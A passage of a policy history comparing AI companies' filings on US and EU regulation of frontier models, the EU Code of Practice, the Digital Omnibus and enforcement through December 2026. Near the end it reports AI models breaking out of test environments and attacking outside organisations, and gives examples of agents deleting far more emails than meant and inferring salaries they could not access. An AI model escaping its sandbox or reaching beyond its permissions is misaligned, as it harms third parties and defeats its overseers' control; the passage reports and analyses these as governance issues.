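Anthropic expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on complex tasks for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment through digital connections.

Anthropic gave two pieces of evidence that the government should prepare. Its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British government institutes. It also tested DeepSeek's R1, which answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the user's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct national security threat.

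Anthropic could restrict access to Claude as it became more capable. R1 answered malicious questions but had too little knowledge to be very dangerous. Anthropic was worried about a later model that would also answer such questions, but with enough added knowledge that it could help someone start a pandemic, and that anyone might be able to download. It therefore wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether American or foreign.

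The company asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the testing agreements the institute had signed with developers. Under its proposal, NIST would develop national security evaluations with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. Testers would need classified computers, since a realistic test of weapons knowledge may contain secrets.

Anthropic wrote that "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems" for critical national security risks, but only if there was evidence that AI posed them. Before requiring tests, the government would need the ability to produce and consider that evidence.

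The 2025 security recommendations were weaker than Anthropic's 2023 plan, though they kept the idea of building better tests before making them mandatory. They did not include registering training runs or stopping the release of a model above a risk threshold. Under them, a developer might have to test a model but remain free to release it even if the result was alarming.

Another difficulty with the condition is that much of the evidence would come from voluntary tests, so there would be less evidence for requiring cooperation from a developer that refuses it. Government testers can partly get around this by examining models after release, as Anthropic did with R1, but by then it is too late to keep an open model from people who would misuse it.

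IBM, by contrast, concluded that it was premature to decide how to manage the risks of open weights. It cited 2024 research by RAND, a policy research organisation, which found that leading models gave people planning a biological attack no advantage over ordinary internet searches. But RAND had studied earlier models, and Anthropic was reporting a change in newer ones. IBM also quoted NTIA's advice against restricting open weights but did not mention that NTIA had advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act.

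### Testing once for every country

Google wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where it has special expertise, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Under Google's proposal, NIST would create voluntary tests and write guidelines on security and "responsible scaling", which generally means adding safeguards as models become more capable. In 2016 Google had called much of the talk about AI's long-term implications "speculative". Now it cited progress toward artificial general intelligence as one reason for new federal work on security.

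Google's most original proposal was "home government" testing. An American developer would work with the US government on a narrow set of rigorous tests, and allied governments would accept the results instead of repeating them. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". If testing took six weeks and ten countries each ran their own tests in turn, a developer would wait more than a year to enter every market, compared with six weeks under mutual recognition.

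That would save much duplicated work, but a mistake by the first government would spread to all the others. Countries that rely on American tests would also need to see enough of the methods to trust them, which is difficult if the methods are classified. Google limited the arrangement to "aligned" countries, so the United States would presumably not have to accept a Chinese government test of a DeepSeek model.

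OpenAI supported voluntary federal testing as part of its exchange, and wanted the government to check foreign models for back doors. It accepted stricter conditions for sales to federal agencies. Approving a cloud product for government use took 12 to 18 months, and OpenAI proposed a faster route that could require a recent outside security test "with all findings addressed". That requirement would attach a consequence to failing a test, but it would protect the government's own data and would not stop a dangerous model from being sold to everyone else.

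According to Carvão and colleagues, Microsoft told OSTP that "properly resourcing NIST is vital", and Amazon supported "appropriate risk-based governance practices" developed with federal agencies. They describe Microsoft as favouring sector-specific rules based on existing law, and they quote nothing from the company that repeats its 2023 support for licensing.

### Andreessen Horowitz on "speculative fear"

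Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarised the firm's filing. It compared AI to computers, noting that the law forbids using a computer to hurt someone but does not tell people how to build one. It called on officials to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection and fill any gaps, instead of imposing "onerous regulatory requirements based on speculative fear".

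Like several filers in 2023, the firm worried about the cost of compliance for start-ups, some of which have no lawyer on staff. In its filing, which Carvão and colleagues quote, the firm complained about compliance rules "based on the math that an engineer uses" and argued that such rules would not change whether a criminal is liable for committing fraud with AI.

But Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic disagreed about what counts as evidence. Suppose a careful experiment finds that 5% of novices can plan the production of a dangerous virus using the internet, and 25% can with a new model, but nobody has yet been hurt or broken a law. Anthropic would probably consider this enough to require testing of similar models. Andreessen Horowitz could still call the danger speculative, since it wanted officials to act on actual misuse.

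The firm's approach has the same weakness as Stability AI's 2024 demand for proof beyond speculation, because waiting for the first case is tolerable for fraud but not for a pandemic. The computer analogy also leaves out that governments regulate how some other products, such as medicines and aircraft, are made without waiting for each new one to injure someone.

CrowdStrike, which sells cybersecurity services, told OSTP that AI had already let "unsophisticated threat actors" reach "nation-state level cyber capabilities", while some other technology companies thought the dangers were hypothetical. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in customers fearing hackers, as Andreessen Horowitz does in its start-ups facing fewer rules.

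### Responsibility for misuse, and disclosure

Google gave the fullest answer on liability. It wrote that the "actor with the most control over a specific step" should bear responsibility for that step and any associated liability. It added, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users."

Those two statements can conflict. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but so carelessly that a well-known trick gets around the refusals. A user follows the model's instructions and poisons several people. Google's first statement would make the developer responsible for the training, because it controlled that step, but the second would excuse it because the harm came from misuse. Google didn't explain which statement should prevail.

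In 2024 Google wanted the company closest to the end use to be responsible in most cases, with some way to make sure developers followed good safety practices. Its 2025 wording is more categorical, though Google accepted that developers should tell deployers how they trained a model and how people can oversee it.

OpenAI asked for liability protections without saying who would pay instead. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, also wanted to limit liability, proposing a "SAFETY Act for AI" and opposing rules that would make developers pay for "downstream harms". IBM asked for a clear distinction between the duties of developers and deployers. None of these proposals would help the poisoned users' families unless they could collect damages from the poisoner.

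On disclosure, Google preferred model cards and technical reports, which companies already published voluntarily. It urged the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products, or provide "a roadmap to adversaries on how to circumvent protections". It thought overly broad requirements brought "little public benefit".

The roadmap problem is serious if a law requires a company to publish working methods for defeating its safeguards, but it doesn't apply to a report stating which dangers the company tested for, who ran the tests and whether the model passed. In July, Anthropic called for similar public reporting on safety testing and capability assessments. IBM also went further than Google in one respect, suggesting that developers be required to disclose which datasets they used to train a model.

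The table compares the five filers that took the clearest positions.

| Filer | State laws | Testing | Weights | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preempt frontier security rules for participants | Voluntary, with federal agencies | Balanced export controls, if any | Liability protections for participants |
| Google | Preempt laws affecting frontier models | Voluntary; allies accept the results | Security protocols set through standards | Not the developer's responsibility |
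| Anthropic | No preemption request in its security section | Required if evidence shows critical risk | Better security; some export limits | No proposal in its security section |
| IBM | Preempt AI laws generally | Voluntary self-assessment | No export controls | Separate duties for developers and deployers |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal lead on models; states police harmful conduct | No burdensome duties on model development | Support for open models | Punish the person who breaks the law |

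### The Harvard study

Carvão and colleagues closely read 45 filings selected from the docket: 16 from Big Tech, 5 from smaller technology companies, 4 from venture capital, 6 from industry associations, 3 from other companies, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They also used a language model to classify all 10,068 published comments. Both analyses relied on six "worldviews" from the researchers' earlier work.

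| Worldview | Main concern | Examples the researchers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, growth and light regulation | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, transparency, accountability | IBM, Microsoft, Google |
| Open AI innovator | Open models and shared data | Meta, IBM |
| Safety advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks | Anthropic, Intel |
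| Public interest AI | Rights, equity and public welfare | EFF, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| National security hawk | Defence and strategic competition | Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic |

The researchers found that industry broadly agreed on American leadership, infrastructure and minimal regulation, though companies' positions varied. Older business suppliers such as IBM and Microsoft talked more about trust, while venture capital firms were the most hostile to rules. Advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from industry, with Anthropic a notable exception. The researchers grouped Intel with Anthropic, which is a little misleading because Intel mostly recommended secure hardware and privacy technology. Civil society groups wanted enforceable protections, including audits for bias and ways for injured people to seek redress.

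For the automated part, the researchers first compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on worldview about 85% of the time. The researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, then refined its instructions and corrected a few mistakes by hand. Their final count was:

| Group | Comments |
|---|---|
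| Big Tech | 16 |
| Small Tech, including venture capital | 249 |
| Civil Society | 9,318 |
| Discarded as unserious, off-topic or too vague | 485 |

Gemini assigned 18,703 worldview labels to the 9,583 remaining comments. Most comments received a primary and a secondary label, but 463, all in the Civil Society group, had no valid second label. Most of these 463 strongly opposed AI, often because of its use of copyrighted work, without making detailed policy proposals.

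The researchers published their full instructions to the model, which makes several problems visible. Agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, because both may misread a comment in the same way. The 99% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because about 97% of the retained comments ended up in Civil Society, and a program that gave every comment that label would have been right nearly as often. The 85% figure comes from before the researchers refined the instructions, and they report no accuracy rate against human readers for the final version.

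The instructions also biased the model toward a particular answer on China. The model was to classify a comment as National Security Hawk if it emphasised American leadership in the context of international competition or the national interest, yet "compete with China" was listed as a typical Accelerationist phrase. OSTP had asked in its notice how to preserve American dominance, so a filer that repeated the question could be classified as a National Security Hawk. The list of hawkish phrases also included "safety act for AI", the name of True Ventures' plan to limit liability.

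The limit of two labels matters for catastrophic risk because companies had started to discuss that risk as a security problem. A comment about preventing an AI-assisted biological attack could reasonably be labelled safety, national security or both. If the company also wanted faster growth and open models, its comment might not get the safety label.

The researchers discussed trade associations separately in the close reading, but told the model to put "all trade associations or councils" in Civil Society, along with individuals, governments and large companies outside technology. This put the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in the same group as EFF. Among 9,318 comments, the associations would barely change the group's averages. They could affect the industry totals much more, since Big Tech and Small Tech together had only 265 comments. If the associations filed 100 comments, adding them would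 enlarge the industry sample by more than a third.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that frontier developers fund and whose founders include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, also submitted a response. *FMF Response* (2025) describes the Forum's work as developing best practices for managing risks, including the most significant national security risks. It is not one of the 45 filings that the researchers read closely, and their instructions would place it in the Civil Society category. Some developers may have left part of the discussion of risk to the Forum, so their own filings may not show everything they supported.

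Some quotations in the close reading also call for caution. The researchers write that Amazon viewed openness as a vulnerability, but the quotation they cite is about using AI for cyber defence and does not mention open models. They quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of a model could "collapse" the export control regime, but the wording in Anthropic's published version is "significantly harm". They attribute the same phrase about "voluntary—rather than compulsory" standards to both ServiceNow, a software company, and Johnson & Johnson. The two companies may have used a shared draft, or the researchers may have made a mistake.

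The finding about safety advocacy holds in a narrower form. Among the developers whose filings the study quotes, only Anthropic supported required testing for severe risks, and its support was conditional. Google and OpenAI also addressed the danger but wanted to handle it through voluntary cooperation. Google wanted government tests for weapons risks, and OpenAI wanted federal standards for evaluating frontier models. The automated count is weak evidence for or against the finding because its categories mix the subject of a comment with the filer's reasons for raising it.

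Just Security, a law and policy website, compared a smaller selection of filings, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Business Roundtable and several research groups. This avoids the labelling problem, but readers can't use selected filings to estimate how common a view was across the docket.

### What the July plan adopted

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The same day, Anthropic compared the plan with its own filing. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the plan's main measures.

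| Request | Supporters in the docket | July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, IBM, Meta | Considers a state's AI climate when awarding funding |
| Encourage open models | IBM, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Included |
| Build federal testing capacity | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Included, with a focus on national security |
| Speed up permits for energy projects | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon | Included |
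| Use more AI in government | IBM, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Included |
| Require tests if evidence shows critical risk | Anthropic | No requirement |

The large overlap between the companies' requests and the plan doesn't show that the companies changed the administration's mind. Trump's January order had already set the goals of American dominance and fewer barriers to innovation, and companies wrote their requests to fit those goals. Many companies also asked for the same things, so it is hard to credit any one filing. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* welcomed the plan's support for open-source AI and faster permits, and R Street had sent two filings.

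The plan could not give companies the change they most wanted on state laws, preemption, because that requires Congress. Linking federal money to a state's regulatory climate for AI puts pressure on legislators but does not cancel any law. A state that valued its AI rules more than the funding could keep them, and developers would still have to comply.

The AI Safety Institute survived in a different form. The Commerce Department had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the plan supported its evaluations of frontier models. Anthropic had asked the government to preserve the Institute and OpenAI had suggested reimagining it, so both had reason to be fairly satisfied. Anthropic also praised the plan's support for research on interpretability, controlling AI systems and making them resist attacks.

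Anthropic wanted the plan to do more to make leading developers report publicly on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It also objected to the administration's recent reversal of its policy on exporting H20 chips to China, even though the plan described keeping advanced computing power from foreign adversaries as a matter of national security.

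## 2024 to 2026: Europe's code for general-purpose models and changes to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's original proposal had dealt mainly with AI built for a particular use, but the final law also covers general-purpose models, with stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, could seriously affect public health, security, fundamental rights or society, and could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold Anthropic had suggested in 2023 for registering training runs.

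Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The article doesn't specify which risks to assess or how much testing is enough. Those details went into a voluntary Code of Practice, which a company can follow to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

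### Writing the Code

The European Commission opened a consultation on 30 July 2024 and received almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, civil society and universities attended the first plenary meeting that September. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, then wrote the Code. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

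Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft of the code and 19 days on the third. They sent comments through a dedicated platform or survey instead of an American-style docket. The best evidence of industry's objections is therefore what trade associations chose to publish, so individual companies' positions are harder to follow.

### Which risks to assess

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, the experts drafting the code had moved several fundamental-rights risks to an optional list.

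eco, a German internet industry association, argued that developers should have to rule out only risks they could understand. It welcomed the third draft's attention to "high-impact" capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from a digital rights group, objected that the Act itself recognises bias and privacy harms as risks of these models. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become voluntary.

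The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to treat four risks as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists automated AI research as a possible source of risk, no longer as a separate category. Developers must still consider discrimination and privacy when they look for other systemic risks, but may conclude that neither qualifies.

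The first draft defined large-scale discrimination, such as a model ranking job applicants unfairly, as a systemic risk. Under the final text, a developer could argue that this risk is not specific to advanced models because much simpler software also discriminates. That is a fair reading of the Act's definition, but it leaves more of the problem to the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, and the EU has since postponed those rules.

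The catastrophic risks stayed in every version, so a developer that signed the safety chapter had to assess whether people might lose the ability to direct or shut down its model.

For each compulsory risk, the developer sets measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each level requires. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 plan also tied release to a risk threshold, but regulators would have reviewed models above it. Under the Code, the developer writes and applies the criteria itself, then explains its decision to the AI Office.

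### Outside evaluators

The code's first draft committed developers to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", perhaps by the AI Office or private evaluators. The experts also asked how to allow for the evaluation industry's immaturity, an issue BSA and Anthropic had raised in 2023.

Trade associations opposed this commitment more strongly than most. CCIA Europe (2024) said that lawmakers had explicitly rejected mandatory third-party assessment during negotiations on the Act. In March 2025 it was still complaining to Euronews about "burdensome external risk assessments". A joint industry statement published by EuroISPA (2025), which represents internet service providers, called mandatory third-party assessment unnecessarily burdensome and beyond the Act's scope. Another industry paper, which Stieffatre describes in *Future General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, asked only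 that outside assessments be limited to appropriate cases.

The final text is closest to that last request. Developers must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, with two exceptions:

- **A similar model is already acceptable.** The new model must score no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and have no known feature that materially increases the risk.
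- **The developer cannot find anyone.** It must search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk.

The first exception has a weakness. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it, provided the developer knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This weakness matters less for a company's most advanced model, which will usually outscore its predecessors. The second exception gives developers an incentive not to look hard for evaluators, though the Code does require them to give evaluators adequate access, time and computing power.

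CCIA Europe had a reasonable legal point, since Article 55 requires evaluation without saying that outsiders must do it. But no company had to sign the Code. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, raised another objection, that overly complex provisions would use up finite resources for managing risk. This is a good argument against duplicate paperwork but a weaker one against outside testing, which may find dangers that the developer's own staff missed.

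After release, developers must also give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The exception for similar models also applies here.

### Reporting incidents

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In the first draft of the code, the experts added near misses, in which serious harm could have happened but didn't. They set no deadlines and asked for advice on what should count as an incident.

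The joint industry statement objected to complex notification and reporting. Twelve digital associations made a similar complaint in an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. They considered the third draft encouraging but still too cumbersome.

The final Code has fixed deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

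| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Developers must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final rules on deadlines are more demanding than those in the first draft.

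Industry had more success on near misses. The code's final text does not separately require developers to report them, although a developer that reports an actual incident must include relevant patterns, such as data on near misses. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from planes that almost collide. An AI regulator that receives reports only after serious incidents will have fewer warnings before a catastrophe.

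### What the public sees

Under the first draft, developers would publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, but could remove details that would substantially increase risk if published, or commercial information whose sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society of publishing it. CCIA Europe told Euronews that the third draft's transparency and copyright obligations threatened trade secrets. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the same draft had dramatically limited public transparency.

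The final text requires developers to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Developers can remove sensitive commercial information without weighing the removal against the public benefit. The AI Office gets the full framework and a detailed report on each model before release, so the changes mostly affected how much everyone else can read.

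AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still considered the summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework at all. That is true, but the word "necessary" lets a reluctant company argue that it need not publish. The final text moved further towards industry on this issue than on the other three in dispute.

### The guidelines

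The Commission also had to decide which models and companies the rules covered. It consulted on guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and published them on 18 July. Its preliminary approach set the threshold for a general-purpose model at about 10^22 training operations. The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10^23, which excluded more small models.

A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so very few customers would exceed the threshold. The rule helps small companies that adapt models, but it keeps the main duties on the original developer. Google and Meta had argued for putting more responsibility on companies closer to the end use.

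### Who signed

The Commission confirmed the Code on 1 August 2025, and Euronews reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, saying that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". The Code was also difficult to follow for a company that published its models' weights, because a developer may have to withdraw or recall a model whose risks become unacceptable, and published weights are hard to recall.

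Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, described the rest of the Code, which covers transparency and copyright, as "overreach". xAI was therefore not objecting to assessing catastrophic risk. No Chinese company signed.

The Commission promised companies that signed the Code less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company liked the Code, and better evidence that it thought the terms were acceptable.

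The signatures also show that associations and their members can differ. On the day the Code was published, CCIA Europe said in its statement *AI Act* (2025) that the final version imposed "a disproportionate burden". Among its members, Google and Amazon signed within weeks, but Meta did not.

The number of signatories is weak evidence about frontier AI because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, and its *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 in September. None of the eight signatories that disappeared from the list was a major developer.

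### Industry's access to the drafting

Companies that would have to follow the Code had their own workshop with the drafters on 23 October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drafters listed responses from that workshop among the sources for their first draft. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters argued that large American companies had influenced the Code and warned that it could become a meaningless document that merely legitimised what companies already did.

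The European Commission has described the process differently, emphasising wide participation in the plenary and its four working groups. Independent experts, rather than companies, drafted the code. The drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

A separate workshop is easy to justify, since developers know most about how to test their models. Industry's greater advantage was that the Code was voluntary. Stieffatre reported that the third draft was late partly because it was uncertain whether certain companies would sign. A code that every large developer refused to sign would have been nearly useless, so the drafters were under more pressure to address developers' objections than CAIDP's.

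The drafts suggest that industry had real but limited influence. The provisions on discrimination, near misses and publication all moved toward what industry wanted, but outside evaluation stayed in the code. Not all companies wanted fewer requirements. *EU AI Act*, by Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models, praised the third draft for making decisions about release more transparent and for requiring strong scientific evidence.

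### The end of the AI Liability Directive

The Code aims to prevent harm and does not cover compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims seeking compensation prove fault. In February 2025 it listed the directive for withdrawal in its annual work programme, saying that it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew the proposal later that year. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, opposed the decision.

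In the earlier consultations, trade associations such as DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for new liability rules, while larger companies asked for targeted measures. The withdrawn directive was fairly targeted because it kept fault as the basis of a claim.

The law that industry avoided was milder on developers than the revised Product Liability Directive, under which victims do not have to prove carelessness. The directive became law and applies from 9 December 2026.

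The product law covers death, injury and property damage, so it would apply to at least some catastrophes. But someone whose only harm is being unfairly refused a loan by a bank's AI now has to rely mostly on national law and existing rules on discrimination and data protection.

### The Digital Omnibus

As the Code ran late, industry asked for more time. Responding to a consultation on the EU's strategy for AI adoption, CCIA Europe (2025) asked the Commission to postpone the Act's timetable because the rules for general-purpose models would apply in less than two months, while the Code, the guidelines and a template for summarising training data were all unfinished.

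The complaint was fair because the final Code appeared only 23 days before the rules took effect. But companies already had a year to adjust before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026, and the Commission kept both dates.

Companies had more success with the rules for high-risk uses. From 16 September to 14 October 2025, the Commission asked for evidence on simplifying EU digital law. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the completion of technical standards, with final deadlines in case the standards were late. The Parliament and member states chose fixed dates instead. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would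 have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

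Companies did not get everything they wanted. The Commission had proposed delaying the labelling rule until February 2027, but lawmakers shortened the delay by two months, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Omnibus also added prohibitions and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban covers the companies that supply the tools, while SIIA and Stability AI, in the American docket on open weights, had wanted to punish the people who make or share such images of adults.

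The delay mostly affects rules on ordinary harms, such as unfair hiring, and leaves the duties on catastrophic risk in place. The Commission is still consulting on the details of the postponed rules. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission will take comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

### Enforcement in December 2026

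Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in annual sales could therefore be fined up to €600 million. But the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

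The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, had found the Office very cooperative before it sent the requests.

By then the Office had a serious case to consider. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese outlet Yicai.

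In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

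The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. It may, because Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use, and the Code applies throughout a model's life. But a voluntary code cannot remove a legal exemption, and a company could argue that a model it has never released is still research.

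Several safety groups want the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. Outside evaluators could do some of this checking, but the Code lets developers choose them.

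## Late 2025 to December 2026: state laws, AI agents and proposed limits

After the Action Plan, US agencies asked narrower questions. OSTP asked which federal rules were holding AI back, and NIST's testing centre asked how to secure AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, asked about a theory under which federal law would override some state AI laws. None of these requests focused on testing or limiting the most capable models. Companies dealt with that subject outside the dockets in 2026, in an agreement with the White House, a draft bill and two public statements.

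### OpenAI's second offer

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked for examples of federal laws, rules and processes that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and accepted comments until 27 October 2025. In the same docket, Richards (2025) wrote on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the Chamber strongly supported the Action Plan.

OpenAI's filing, signed by Lehane (2025), is mostly about electricity. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, so OpenAI asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. OSTP's question explains some of this emphasis, because slow permits for power lines do hold AI back, but not why OpenAI also asked for manufacturing tax credits and a strategic copper reserve, which have little to do with removing regulations.

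The last of the filing's four parts repeated OpenAI's March proposal that Congress give liability protections, such as preemption of state laws on frontier safety and security, to companies that voluntarily work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI still didn't say what a company must do to qualify, or who would pay if a participant's model hurt someone. It was clearer about what states could keep doing, including piloting policies on child safety, AI education and job training.

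The best part of the filing covers laws that hinder safety testing. If a model being tested reveals controlled technical details about a nerve agent to an engineer who is a foreign citizen, US export rules can treat that as an export, even if both the engineer and the computer are in California. OpenAI wanted a general authorisation for this kind of safety work. It also wanted immunity from prosecution for approved tests of whether a model produces child sexual abuse material, since running such a test might otherwise be a crime. Both changes would help outside testers as well as OpenAI, and neither depends on preemption.

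Other requests would weaken the checks on developers. OpenAI wanted regulators to presume that a company following NIST's risk framework meets the regulators' core standards. But the framework is general, so a company could follow it conscientiously and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI also wanted to exempt sensitive technical data that companies share with CAISI from public records requests. CAISI would report on its testing every year, but the public might learn only that the tests had taken place and not their results.

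OpenAI was open to some outside checks. It said any future federal regulation should rely on accredited conformity assessment rather than "prescriptive checklists". But it also wanted such regulations to expire unless renewed, and it didn't propose any for frontier models.

### Agents that cause harm without an attacker

An AI agent chooses actions and carries them out using tools such as a web browser or an email account. From 8 January to 9 March, CAISI (2026) took public comments on the security of agents, warning that unchecked risks might affect public safety. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive comments.

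In its docket filing, Anthropic (2026) says that NIST's documents on securing AI consider outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse it, but have no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions, and still does something harmful.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a certain person, but means only the emails that fit both descriptions. Suppose the mailbox holds 300 emails from last month and 200 from that person, with 12 in both groups. The user expects to lose 12 emails, but the agent deletes 488. No attacker was involved, and the agent's reading of the instruction was arguably the more natural one. In another example, an agent has no access to salary records but infers employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information it is allowed to read.

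These cases resemble the "negative side effects" in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The cases are minor, but the same failure in an agent that controls more important systems could be much worse. The Hugging Face attack that OpenAI disclosed in July was worse than any of Anthropic's examples, because the models had also broken out of their test environment.

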